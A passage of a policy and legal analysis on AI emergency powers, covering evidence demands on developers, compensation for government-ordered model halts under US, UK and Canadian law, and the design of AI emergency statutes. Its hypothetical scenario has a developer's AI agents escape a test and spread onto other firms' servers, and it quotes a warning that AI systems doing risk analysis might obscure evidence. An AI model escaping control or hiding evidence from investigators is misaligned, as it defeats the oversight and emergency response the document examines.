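Companies worry first about trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, as saying that an earlier federal bill's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". The risk is real, because a model's training methods are very valuable to a rival. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this risk by letting developers require auditors to read sensitive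 material on the premises, without copying it. It also exempts verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. An emergency demand can be narrower still, because officials tracing escaped agents need activity logs and have little use for training methods. Perez sensibly adds that a company should not be able to escape scrutiny just by calling something sensitive.

If officials copied a model's weights, thieves and foreign spies would have a second place to steal them from. The American government has lost very sensitive data before, including background-check records on more than 20 million people in a theft discovered in 2015. Officials should therefore inspect weights where they are and make the developer preserve them. They would need their own copy only if they had good reason to think the developer would destroy or alter the original.

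#### Searches and self-incrimination

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let workplace-safety inspectors enter without a warrant. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the Court said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. Ortega cites federal inspectors who can make unannounced visits to laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Those laboratories have to register with the government first, whereas American AI developers have no comparable history of regulation.

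A judge can approve a safety inspection without evidence of a crime if it follows reasonable rules set in advance, and a duty judge could do so within hours. If officials only want documents, the company must normally have a chance to object before it faces a penalty, but a short hearing the same day could provide that. In a true emergency, officials can act without a warrant, as firefighters do when they enter a burning building. The test scenario might not qualify, since nobody is in evident danger. Federal law gives customers' conversations additional protection, but the escaped agents came from the developer's own test, so most of the relevant logs would be the company's own records.

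An American company cannot refuse to produce its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. But an engineer who had switched off a safeguard could refuse to answer questions unless the government promised not to use the answers, or anything derived from them, to prosecute that engineer. In an emergency that promise would usually be worth making, even though it might make a later trial of the engineer impossible. English law extends the privilege to companies too, so a British statute would have to say whether it overrode the privilege.

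#### Servers in other countries

Officials cannot enter a data centre in another country, but they can sometimes obtain records held there. Since 2018, American law has let investigators obtain data that cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction store abroad. An agreement in force since 2022 lets British investigators send some orders directly to American providers, but only for serious crimes. They may not use it to target American companies, so it would not get them an American developer's own logs.

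In the test scenario, the quickest solution would be for each government to collect the evidence in its own country and share it. They could agree now on a format, contacts and secrecy rules. Britain would still depend on American cooperation, because the more important records are in the United States.

#### Staff who can read the evidence

The best-supported objection is that officials might not understand the information they receive. Perez notes that incident reports go to the emergency services office in California and to an office in the financial regulator in New York, and that neither state's law ensures that the recipient has the technical knowledge to act on them. Ortega's proposal does not cover the agency's technical capacity.

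The agents in the July attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages. One person reading a message every ten seconds would need about eight days without a break. Officials would have to use AI tools to sort the messages, and those tools might hide evidence. Anthropic warns in its safety policy, as quoted by Perez, that future AI systems doing much of the company's risk analysis might be capable of "obfuscation of evidence". Investigators should at least use a different developer's model and check a sample of the messages by hand.

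Without trained people ready to help, an AI agency that used a power to demand evidence in an emergency would mostly receive files it could not interpret in time. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every nuclear plant. An AI agency could do the same with a small team because there are few frontier developers. It could also sign contracts in advance with outside researchers and have them practise on real logs.

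## Compensation when a government halts an AI developer

If the US government ordered an American developer to suspend a model for two weeks, the developer would probably get no compensation. Courts have rejected similar claims from the owners of gold mines that the government closed during the Second World War and of businesses that had to shut during the Covid pandemic. The developer would have a better claim if officials took its weights and used them, or kept the model off the market until it was obsolete. British ministers can confiscate property without paying for it, although human-rights law limits this power. Canada's emergency statute provides for compensation.

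### What counts as a taking in American law

Under the Fifth Amendment, private property may not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Compensation is mainly a remedy for lawful orders. A company that thinks an order is unlawful normally asks a court to block it, while one that claims compensation accepts the order and sues for money, usually in the Court of Federal Claims.

In a physical taking, the government seizes or occupies property, and it must pay even if it later gives the property back. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for soldiers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government owed the owner compensation for its lost customer base as well as rent for the plant.

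In a regulatory taking, the owner keeps the property, but a rule restricts its use so severely that courts treat the rule as a seizure. Judges decide most of these claims with three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let New York City block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. They consider how much the rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. A physical invasion favours the owner on the last factor, while a general rule for the common good favours the government.

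Model weights are probably property, because the US Supreme Court held in 1984 that a pesticide maker's trade secrets counted as property. Revenue has less protection because courts generally don't treat doing business as property in itself.

### The gold mines

The closest precedent for a shutdown order is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co* (1958). In 1941 the United States was short of copper and similar metals, and of the machinery to mine them. The War Production Board gave gold mines the lowest priority for supplies, and by March 1942 they had only the equipment already on hand. Copper mines then ran short of skilled workers, so on 8 October 1942 the Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their miners would move to copper mines. The gold mines had to stop breaking new ore within seven days and all work except maintenance within 60. The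 order exempted small mines and let owners appeal on grounds of hardship. It stayed in force until 30 June 1945.

Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims. Three others lost because they couldn't show they would have had enough supplies to keep operating without the order. The government estimated it might owe $30 million to $60 million in all. In 1958, almost 16 years after the order, the Supreme Court reversed the decision, and the six companies received no compensation.

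The majority reasoned that the government had never occupied the mines or used their equipment, and did not need the gold. It only wanted the mines to stop using scarce machinery and workers. A rule that denies owners the most profitable use of their property is not necessarily a taking. The Court was also reluctant to award compensation for lost income in wartime, when many people lose their lives or their freedom without payment.

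Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the closure left the owners with no profitable use of their mines and gave the government everything it could have got by seizing the mines and leaving them idle. If it had seized them, it would have had to pay the owners. He added that this was the only order of the war that closed a lawful, productive industry.

An order to suspend a hosted model resembles the gold order, because the developer keeps its weights, staff and machines, and the government does not want to use the model. The developer could answer that there is no war and that the order singles out one company. Harlan's dissent would help it less than it might expect, because he stressed that Congress had never found gold mining harmful and used this to distinguish earlier rulings on wartime bans on alcohol. A government that halts a model does so because it thinks the model is dangerous.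 Harlan's argument would have helped Anthropic more in June, when outside experts disputed the danger, than it would help the developer in the test scenario, whose agents are on other companies' servers.

To avoid losing as the three companies did in the lower court, a developer would also have to show that it would have kept selling the model if the government had done nothing. If it would have suspended the service anyway to look for its agents, the order would have cost it little.

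### Destroying property to prevent harm

On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, American soldiers destroyed several oil companies' terminals there. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The Supreme Court upheld that refusal 7–2 in *United States v. Caltex* (1952), abridged in Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause*. The Court reasoned that the Army had destroyed the terminals rather than keeping them for later use.

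The Court relied partly on the public-necessity rule, under which officials facing imminent peril may destroy a few people's property to save many others without owing compensation. The traditional example is pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading. Justice Douglas, dissenting, wanted the government to pay because the terminals were not a public nuisance and the Army had destroyed them to help win the war. His argument would not help a developer whose model weights were themselves the danger.

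The necessity rule protects the government only if it can show an actual emergency and imminent danger. For that reason, a federal appeals court in 2013 let a timber company sue over trees that the Forest Service had burned while fighting wildfires. Advocates of an AI emergency statute want officials to act before anyone is hurt, but the earlier officials act, the harder it is for the government to plead necessity afterwards. In the test scenario nobody has died and nobody has measured any loss, so the plea would be weak.

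Officials would seldom have a reason to delete a developer's original weights. They would more often want to delete copies that escaped agents had left on other companies' servers, and the developer would lose nothing because it would still have the original. However, wiping those servers could destroy the files of innocent customers, and even they might not get compensation under the Constitution. In 2023 another appeals court denied it to a Texas woman whose house the police had wrecked while trying to capture an armed fugitive.

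### Asset freezes and Covid closures

When the government freezes an asset, the owner keeps it but can't use or sell it. Courts have usually refused to compensate owners. In 1981 the Supreme Court let the president cancel American companies' legal claims on frozen Iranian assets, partly because the companies had obtained those claims under licences the government could revoke. In 2002 a federal appeals court rejected a compensation claim from an oil executive whom the Treasury had linked to Libya. His share options had expired while the freeze stopped him from using them.

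The options case is worrying for a developer because a model, like an option, loses its value while it sits unused. But the government froze those options as part of sanctions on a foreign state, so a developer with no foreign ties could argue that the case doesn't apply to it.

A 2008 ruling is more relevant to seized weights. Federal investigators took a wholesaler's prescription drugs as evidence against a pharmacy and kept them until they expired. The wholesaler had done nothing wrong, but an appeals court held that the government owed it no compensation, because seizing evidence for a criminal case is not a taking for public use. Weights that prosecutors held for a year could likewise become nearly worthless. The developer could protect itself by keeping a copy, if the government let it.

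Most business owners who sought compensation for Covid closures also lost. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in 2020 that the state's closure order was temporary and did not take anyone's property. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Mississippi tanning salon, which a city had closed for about seven weeks. But in 2024 an appeals court let landlords sue over the federal eviction ban, because they said it had forced them to house tenants who weren't paying, which resembles a physical occupation.

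| What the government does | Closest ruling | Does it probably owe the developer money? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends the hosted service for a short time | Gold mines and Covid closures | No |
| Holds the weights as criminal evidence | Drug wholesaler | No |
| Seizes the weights and runs the model itself | Army laundry | Yes |
| Deletes stray copies from other firms' servers | *Caltex* | No |
| Deletes the developer's only copy | *Caltex* | Arguable: it depends on how immediate the danger was |

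### A 14-day halt in the test scenario

The developer in the test scenario earns about $33.3 million a day, so a 14-day halt would cost it about $467 million in revenue. If running costs are again 60% of revenue and stop during the halt, its net loss is about $187 million. The table assumes the same cost share for longer halts and that the model can be sold for 18 months before better ones replace it.

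| Length of halt | Revenue lost | Loss after running costs | Share of an 18-month life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $467 million | $187 million | 3% |
| 45 days, the most a provisional FRONTIER Act order can last | $1.5 billion | $600 million | 8% |
| 135 days, adding one final order | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 25% |
| One year | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | 67% |

The first *Penn Central* factor is economic cost, and losing 3% of a model's commercial life is far too small a loss to support a claim for compensation. In 1915 the Supreme Court allowed Los Angeles to ban brickmaking in one district without compensation, although the owner of a brickyard there said the ban cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000. The developer might lose more if customers left for good. Losing 5% of them would reduce revenue by $50 million a month, or $600 million over a year, which is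 more than the loss from the halt itself. But courts usually treat lost customers as a side effect that the government need not pay for, unless the government has taken over the whole business, as it did with the laundry.

The developer would also struggle to show that the order upset reasonable expectations. Since June 2026, every frontier developer has known that the government might force a model off the market. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". A developer that released its model after an AI emergency statute took effect would have an even weaker claim to have been surprised.

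The character of the order does not favor either the government or the company as clearly. The government would stop a danger and gain no property, but it would place the whole cost on one company. Whether that is unfair depends largely on whether the company caused the danger.

#### The developer's own fault

Nobody has a right to run agents on another company's servers without permission, so an order that stops the agents takes nothing from the developer. An order that suspends the whole service also stops lawful uses, such as a hospital summarising records with the model. If officials could have stopped the agents without cutting off the hospital, the developer's fault would not fully justify the wider order. A developer that was not at fault would have a stronger claim to compensation. For example, if a foreign spy had stolen its weights despite good security, a judge might see less reason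 to make it bear the whole cost of a halt.

#### Broken contracts

The developer may have to refund customers who paid in advance, or pay penalties for interrupting their service. It probably couldn't recover this money from the government. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, so the company couldn't honour a valuable contract with a buyer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so the buyer received no compensation. A customer such as Legion, which sued the government in June over losing Fable 5, would face the same obstacle if it asked for compensation.

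A company sued by its customers for breach of contract can usually defend itself by showing that a government order made it impossible to fulfil the contract. This defence can fail if the company's own fault led to the order. The developer in the test scenario might therefore lose its revenue and also owe its customers damages, unless its contracts limited what it had to pay.

### An indefinite halt

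A halt with no end date would give the developer a much stronger claim to compensation, although the gold mines got none after being closed for more than two and a half years. The gold was still in the ground when the closure ended in 1945, whereas a frontier model that a developer could not sell for that long would be nearly worthless.

The Supreme Court's treatment of temporary bans also helps the developer's claim. In 2002 it refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking, because land recovers its value when a ban ends and judges should consider the property's whole life. By the same reasoning, a one-year halt would take up two-thirds of the life of a model sold for 18 months.

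The developer probably couldn't use the rule that the government must pay automatically when it removes all of a property's economic value. The Court announced that rule for land in 1992 and said that owners of other commercial property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. The developer would have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors and show that it had no other valuable use for the weights. It might still use them to train a successor, for example, although an order under the FRONTIER Act could rule that out because such orders normally cover successors trained this way.

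A blameless developer might well win compensation after a year. The developer in the test scenario would probably still lose while its agents remained a danger, but it would have a serious claim if the government kept the model off the market after the danger had passed. If it won, it would receive the model's fair market value, not the $12 billion in lost revenue. A well-informed buyer would pay much less for a model whose agents had escaped control.

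### Britain and the European Convention

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers requisition, confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation". The explicit wording matters because English courts presume that Parliament does not mean to take property without paying for it. Ministers can also prohibit an activity, such as running a particular model, and the Act does not mention compensation for that.

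The best-known British case on wartime destruction arose from facts similar to those in *Caltex*. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate*, the House of Lords held by three to two in 1964 that the Crown owed the company compensation. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which removed the right to compensation, including for past losses, when the Crown lawfully damages or destroys property in war. That Act does not cover a peacetime AI emergency, but the episode shows that Parliament can take away a British company's common-law right to compensation.

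Human-rights law is harder for ministers to avoid. The Civil Contingencies Act treats emergency regulations as subordinate legislation under the Human Rights Act, so a court can strike them down if they breach rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, which it could not do to an Act of Parliament. Regulations that confiscated property without compensation could therefore fail in court even though the Civil Contingencies Act expressly allows them.

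The First Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions, including those of companies. If a government deprives someone of property, it must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. If it only controls how the owner uses the property, it must strike a fair balance between the owner and the public, and compensation is one factor courts consider. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid for the guns people handed in but not for gun dealers' lost future business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected dealers' complaints in 2000.

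Controls on use can still become so severe that the government has to pay compensation. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court ruled for a salmon fisherman after a regulator cut his permitted catch by about 95% without compensating him. If someone else's agents broke into the English cloud firm's data centre, the government could almost certainly lawfully disconnect the affected machines for a few days without payment, but it would probably have to pay if it closed the data centre for several months.

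### Canada's promise to pay

Canada's 1988 Emergencies Act requires the government to award "reasonable compensation" to anyone who suffers loss, injury or damage because of something done under its emergency powers. Claimants don't have to prove a taking, so compensation can cover lost income. Anyone who accepts the money must give up the right to sue the government over the same loss. Claimants can appeal the award to an assessor, who is a Federal Court judge. The cabinet can set payment criteria and maximum amounts by regulation.

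If Canada halted the developer's service under this Act, the company could claim some of its lost income without having to argue from earlier cases about gold mines or railway terminals. The government could reply that it is not reasonable to compensate a company for an emergency the company caused. Canada would be wise to settle that question by regulation before a developer files a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars.

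### What the American bills leave out

The AI Kill Switch Act, as drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives, does not compensate a company for obeying an order or protect it from lawsuits for doing so. The bill's requirement to preserve model weights at least makes it unlikely that the original weights would be destroyed.

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act, in the July U.S. House text, has the same two omissions. Another part of the bill limits lawsuits against the private verifiers that check developers' safeguards, so its drafters considered liability. Neither bill appears to stop a developer from suing for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The FRONTIER Act requires attempts to block or overturn an order to go to one court, but a claim for compensation does not try to do either.

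The lack of compensation is most troubling for provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act, because courts generally can't block them. In the gold-mine case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the usual remedy for arbitrary government action is a court order blocking it, not compensation. If a provisional order lapsed before a final order was issued, the developer would probably get neither remedy.

#### Protecting firms that obey

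Two of the older American statutes protect companies better than the new bills would. Under the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects people who rely on it in good faith. In 2022, Canada similarly barred civil lawsuits against banks for complying with its order to freeze the accounts of people involved in the truckers' protests.

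Congress should copy this protection into any AI emergency statute. It costs taxpayers almost nothing, and it removes a reason for a developer to delay a shutdown while its lawyers read customer contracts. Cloud providers need the protection even more, because they may have to disconnect customers who have nothing to do with the emergency. It should cover the shutdown but not the original escape, so that the owners of the servers could still sue the developer.

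Companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Vietnam War, some of it under compulsory orders, later settled with sick veterans and asked the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court refused in 1996, ruling that the Defense Production Act gave the companies a defence against lawsuits but no right to reimbursement.

### Whether governments should pay

A developer that reports an escape under current law risks losing $467 million in two weeks. If it expected some compensation, it would have less reason to stay silent or describe the incident as harmless. American bird flu policy works partly this way. The Agriculture Department pays farmers for birds that officials order killed but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. Large farms must also have a plan for keeping disease out, and the payments don't cover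 income farmers lose while their barns are empty.

Compensation might also make officials more careful. Lutnick's order to Anthropic had no end date and cost the government very little, at least directly. If each extra week had cost his department tens of millions of dollars, he would have had a reason to test the jailbreak quickly. But this effect depends on whose budget the money comes from. Most court awards against the federal government are paid from a permanent fund at the Treasury, so the department that issues a bad order may bear little of the cost.

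The cost of compensation could also deter necessary orders, because officials who had to find $467 million might wait another day for better evidence while the agents spread. Full compensation would also reward risky behaviour, because a developer could keep the profits from weak safeguards while taxpayers paid when those safeguards failed. Insurance might limit this problem if insurers charged careless companies more, but nobody has much experience pricing the risk that an AI system escapes.

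The arguments against compensation are strongest for revenue lost by a developer that caused the emergency, and weak for everyone else. A statute could pay cloud firms and their customers for property that officials destroy, and pay a developer only if a review found that the government lacked adequate evidence for the order. In the test scenario, the developer would receive nothing for its two weeks of lost sales, while the two cloud firms could recover the cost of cleaning their servers. The statute could also encourage early reporting by repaying part of the direct cost of a shutdown, such as moving hospitals to a backup, if the developer had reported the escape within 24 hours. This repayment would cost far less than $467 million. The money should come from the budget of the department that issued the order, but only after the emergency, so that officials don't have to find the funds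 before they act.

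## Whether a dedicated statute would misdefine the risk or be used too readily

Critics of AI emergency statutes mainly object that legislators will define the emergency wrongly and that officials will use the power too readily. Britain's experience in the Covid pandemic lends support to the second objection. Ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a public-health Act instead of the general emergency law, which gave Parliament the most control. The first objection is harder to test, though the AI Kill Switch Act may already define the emergency wrongly.

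### The case against defining an AI emergency in advance

Legislators tend to write emergency laws soon after something has gone wrong, when they know much more about that incident than about the next one. A statute written after July 2026 would naturally describe agents that escape from a test and break into another company's servers. The next crisis might involve a model that gives thousands of hospitals the same bad advice, or agents from several companies that each follow their instructions but together jam a payment system. No system would have escaped in either case, and each developer could say that its own was under control. A law whose only test was the amount of harm threatened would cover all three cases.

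Britain's Cabinet Office made the same point about disease in its 2021 reply to a House of Lords report on the pandemic, saying that "No two public health emergencies will be the same" (quoted in New Law Journal, 2021).

In the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, argued for preparing for disruption whatever its cause. In his experience, businesses told about a specific threat decide that it probably won't happen to them, whereas businesses told to keep their service running prepare for anything. He also doubted that Britain needed more resilience legislation, because a letter from a bank's regulator gets results faster than clauses in an Act. He was not discussing AI emergency powers, and the comparison with banks is limited because a bank obeys its regulator's letter knowing that the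 regulator can stop it from operating as a bank. No British regulator has that power over an AI developer.

Legislators write general emergency laws after incidents too, which weakens the contrast with a dedicated statute. Britain overhauled its emergency law after fuel protests and floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001. The resulting Civil Contingencies Act lists disruption to energy supplies and transport among the harms it covers, but not loss of control over software.

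A law written after one incident can still fit the next if its terms are broad enough. The SARS outbreak of 2002–2004 prompted Parliament to amend the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 in 2008. The amended Act let ministers respond to the spread of infection in general, so it covered Covid twelve years later. But the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) points out that Parliament may not have expected in 2008 that ministers would use the Act to confine healthy people to their homes. An AI statute that covered any dangerous behaviour by an AI system would seldom fail to apply in a crisis, but it might also authorise orders that nobody had debated.

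### The case that a narrow power will be used too easily

A minister who declares a general emergency has to tell the country that it faces serious damage. Parliament may have to return from recess, and the opposition will demand evidence. An order to one AI company, by contrast, looks like a technical matter, and most people may not notice it. Once an agency has the power and staff trained to use it, officials will also fear blame for holding back. If they leave a model running and it causes a disaster, people will ask why they did nothing, whereas an unnecessary two-week shutdown mostly hurts one company and its customers.

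A legislature may accept weak controls on an AI emergency power because it covers only one technology. But when hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on the same model, an order to switch it off could disrupt as much of daily life as many general emergency measures do. A president could also use the power against a company he disliked, as Charlie Bullock pointed out about the FRONTIER Act.

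### How British ministers chose their powers in the pandemic

In March 2020 ministers could have acted under the Civil Contingencies Act, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, or a new law. They introduced the Coronavirus Act 2020, which dealt with matters such as recruiting health workers and managing deaths but did not include a lockdown power for England. They imposed lockdowns there under the 1984 Act, mostly through an urgent procedure that let regulations take effect before Parliament had seen them.

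| Control | Civil Contingencies Act | 1984 Act, urgent procedure | Coronavirus Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lets ministers act before a vote | An emergency, a need for the measure and urgency | The minister's opinion that the matter is urgent | Parliament voted on the Act first, after three sitting days |
| Deadline for Parliament's approval | 7 days after ministers lay the regulations | 28 days | A Commons vote every six months on keeping the temporary powers |
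| Can Parliament change the measures? | Yes | No | It could amend the bill, but the six-monthly vote is all or nothing |
| How long they last | 30 days, then new regulations | As long as the minister decides | Two years, with a possible six-month extension |

Ministers said they could not lawfully have used the Civil Contingencies Act for Covid. Michael Gove, then the Cabinet Office minister, argued that the Act was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue", while Covid had been a developing threat. The House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020) rejected this argument. The Act's explanatory notes list an epidemic among possible emergencies, and all the legal experts the committee asked thought the government had misread the law.

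Gove argued that ministers could use the Act only for unforeseen emergencies. That reading would almost rule out using it for AI agents that escape from a test, because researchers have warned about loss of control for years. The Act contains no such condition, but officials who received the same legal advice might still hesitate to use it.

Penny Mordaunt, another minister, told the committee that the choice was legal, not political. Her follow-up letter suggested otherwise, because it listed as drawbacks the Act's deadlines, Parliament's power to amend the regulations and the courts' power to strike them down. The committee found it "troubling" that she cited these safeguards as a reason not to use the Act.

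Other reasons for avoiding the Act were better. It lets the British government make rules for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without their governments' consent, which could have caused a political fight during the pandemic. Two former Supreme Court judges also told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the Act's condition about existing legislation might have been an obstacle, since ministers already had the 1984 Act.

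#### What the weaker controls allowed

The first lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons debated them 39 days later, on 4 May. When MPs debated the third set of amendments on 15 June, the fourth had already been in force for three days, and MPs never debated it. By the spring of 2021, ministers had used the urgent procedure at least 86 times. Across all the Acts they used, 398 of 425 sets of Covid regulations had become law before ministers presented them to Parliament.

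Some of this haste was unnecessary. On 11 May 2020 the government advised people to wear face coverings. It used the urgent procedure to make them compulsory on public transport from 15 June, although five weeks was enough time for a vote. The legal blog obiterj (2025) notes that ministers first used the power when Parliament was not meeting and kept using it when Parliament could meet.

Less scrutiny also meant more mistakes. The first regulations made it an offence to leave home without a reasonable excuse but did not make clear whether someone who went out to buy food had to go straight home. A woman was fined £660 for "loitering" at Newcastle station under a provision that applied only to infected people.

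This is good evidence that ministers who can choose between laws will favour the one with weaker controls. Covid would have met almost any definition of an emergency, so the same example is poor evidence that a narrow law makes ministers readier to declare one. The US Department of Energy's use of a loosely worded electricity power to keep a coal plant open is better evidence that narrow laws can be used too readily.

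### What the committees and the Covid-19 Inquiry wanted instead

Neither parliamentary committee concluded that Britain should rely on general emergency law alone. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee suggested using the Civil Contingencies Act as a "stop-gap" while Parliament properly examined a more specific law. It wanted any such law to have safeguards equivalent to the Act's, including regular renewal.

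The House of Lords Constitution Committee went further in favour of a specific law. It found that a lockdown power written for Covid would have improved Parliament's oversight and might have made the rules clearer, because MPs would have debated the power with Covid in mind. The government evidently could have drafted one, since the Coronavirus Act gave Scotland and Northern Ireland equivalent powers. The committee also warned that using the Civil Contingencies Act would not have solved every problem. Its powers are much broader than those in the 1984 Act, and renewing every measure each month would have sent Parliament large batches of regulations in quick succession.

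The Covid-19 Inquiry reached similar conclusions in November 2025. It called for more parliamentary scrutiny through expiry dates and regular reports on how ministers use their powers, according to the Inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The UK Government (2026) "broadly agrees" with the recommendations.

The pandemic therefore supports the second objection only if a dedicated AI statute has weaker safeguards than general law. Ministers would then probably prefer to use it, even in crises that general law could handle. Equal safeguards would remove that reason to prefer it.

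### Powers that nobody uses

Emergency powers can also be used too rarely. No American president appears to have used section 215A, which gives a precisely defined power over attacks on the electricity grid. The much broader Civil Contingencies Act powers have also gone unused for more than 20 years, so a narrow definition can't be the only cause. Mason cites the legal scholar Clive Walker's explanation from 2014, six years before Covid, that politicians dislike admitting a crisis may be beyond their control and don't want to submit to the Act's accountability mechanisms.

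If that is right, stronger safeguards can defeat their own purpose by leading ministers to use another law. In the pandemic, that law was the 1984 Act, which at least suited the problem. Critics said that ministers had stretched it, but the High Court and the Court of Appeal both held that it authorised a national lockdown. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is a clearer case of stretching. Officials who stretch a law are subject to whatever safeguards it contains, and in that case they were very weak.

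A defender of the present law could reply that legal doubt usefully restrains officials. An official who is unsure whether an order will survive in court may issue a narrower one, and a clear AI power would remove that reason for caution. But the Commerce Department acted in June despite such doubt, which restrains careful officials more than reckless ones.

### Adam Thierer's criticisms of the Kill Switch Act

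Thierer told Reason that by most accounts the system in the Hugging Face attack "was directed to do something, and then did it", and found security flaws along the way. He thought the breach raised legitimate concerns but did not show that the government should require a kill switch in advance. The article also reports a wider concern that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident.

That fairly describes how the sponsors promoted the bill, but its drafting date suggests that they probably did not write it that way. Because of the testing exclusion, the bill's definition may not cover the last incident at all, which is a different fault from describing that incident too closely.

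His doubt that the government could use such a law in time is justified for the July attack, because nobody knew for days whose agents were responsible. But a fast response is sometimes possible, since Anthropic withdrew its models within hours in June. General emergency law would be just as slow when officials don't know whom to order, so his doubt is a reason to expect less from emergency powers of any kind. His warning about "a sort of false baseline of safety" concerns the bill's everyday duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, so safeguards on emergency orders would not address it.

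He worries most about abuse. He thinks a government kill switch over an information or communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he sees First Amendment problems in heavy-handed attempts to regulate content. The Kill Switch Act gives him reason to worry, because its orders have no end date and the secretary need not publish reasons.

Reason compares the bill to an "internet kill switch" proposed in Congress in 2010. Its sponsors argued that the Communications Act of 1934 already gave the president a vaguer power to close wire communications in a war or threat of war, and that their proposal would set tighter limits. It failed, partly because critics feared it would threaten free speech and thought that central control would create a single point of failure, and the 1934 power remained. Opponents who defeat an AI statute could get a similar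 result, because the export-control letter would still be available.

### Which objection each reply meets

Supporters of a dedicated statute can propose several safeguards, but most address only one of the two objections, and some strengthen the other.

Letting officials update the triggers would make a poor definition of the risk easier to correct. Ministers took less than four weeks to correct the unclear rule about leaving home, far less time than a new Act would normally take to pass. But the House of Commons first debated the original rule and the correction on the same day, after both had taken effect. A power to redefine AI emergencies during a crisis would have the same weakness, so officials should make most updates in quiet periods, when the legislature has time to object.

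In Britain, the best safeguard against an AI statute that misdefines the risk is to keep general emergency law as a fallback. If the statute covered only loss of control, and a model that was working as designed began giving hospitals dangerous advice, ministers could still use the Civil Contingencies Act. The fallback is much less useful in the United States, where declaring a national emergency gives the president no general power over companies.

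However, a fallback would still let officials choose between laws, and that choice weakened scrutiny in the pandemic. Legislators could build on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's idea of equivalent safeguards by attaching the main safeguards to the type of order instead of to one statute. Any order to restrict an AI system because it was dangerous would then need written reasons and would expire after a set time, whichever Act the official used. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure is a cruder solution because it covers only imminent catastrophic risks.

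#### A draft law kept ready

A government could also draft an AI emergency bill and pass it only when needed. Britain came close to this with the Coronavirus Act, which officials developed from draft legislation prepared after a 2016 simulation of a flu outbreak. They could adapt the text as they learned about the new disease. Legislators finish such a bill after the crisis has begun, so it is less likely to misdescribe the crisis, and ministers can't use its powers without a vote.

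If a draft bill is held back until a crisis, the vote on it may be hurried. Parliament passed the UK's coronavirus bill in three sitting days, without having seen the earlier draft. The House of Lords Constitution Committee recommended showing Parliament such drafts in advance. The UK Government promised only to "always endeavour" to allow this kind of scrutiny in its *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee’s report on COVID-19*. For AI, Britain could publish a draft now and rely on the Civil Contingencies Act for the first days of a crisis. The United States has no comparable law for those days, so it has a stronger reason to pass a statute in advance.

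#### Limits on the orders themselves

Requiring more proof for stronger orders mainly guards against overuse. In the test scenario, officials could order the developer to preserve its logs and block the accounts the agents were using based on the developer's report alone. Disconnecting the affected servers might require confirmation from the firms that own them. To suspend the model for every customer, officials would have to show that these narrower steps had failed or obviously would fail. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, told TechRound that shutdown should be "the last resort, not the main safety strategy", and these requirements would put that principle into law.

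Requiring stronger proof for more severe orders also helps a little with misdefinition. Because the weakest orders do limited harm, a statute could allow them under a broad definition that covers unfamiliar kinds of incident, and keep a strict definition for a full shutdown. This is harder to apply in a fast crisis when only a full shutdown would work and there is little evidence. A statute could allow a shutdown for a day or two on reasonable suspicion, then require the higher standard of proof to continue it.

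A short expiry limits the damage from a bad order but does not help in a crisis that the trigger fails to cover. The expiry also has to be long enough, because ministers who expect to lose a power before they have finished using it may choose another law, as they did in 2020. Renewal can also become a formality. The House of Commons kept the Coronavirus Act in force at its first two six-monthly votes, when the only alternative was to end all the temporary powers together. Legislators reviewing an AI order should be able to keep the part that blocks the escaped agents and drop the part that cuts off hospitals.

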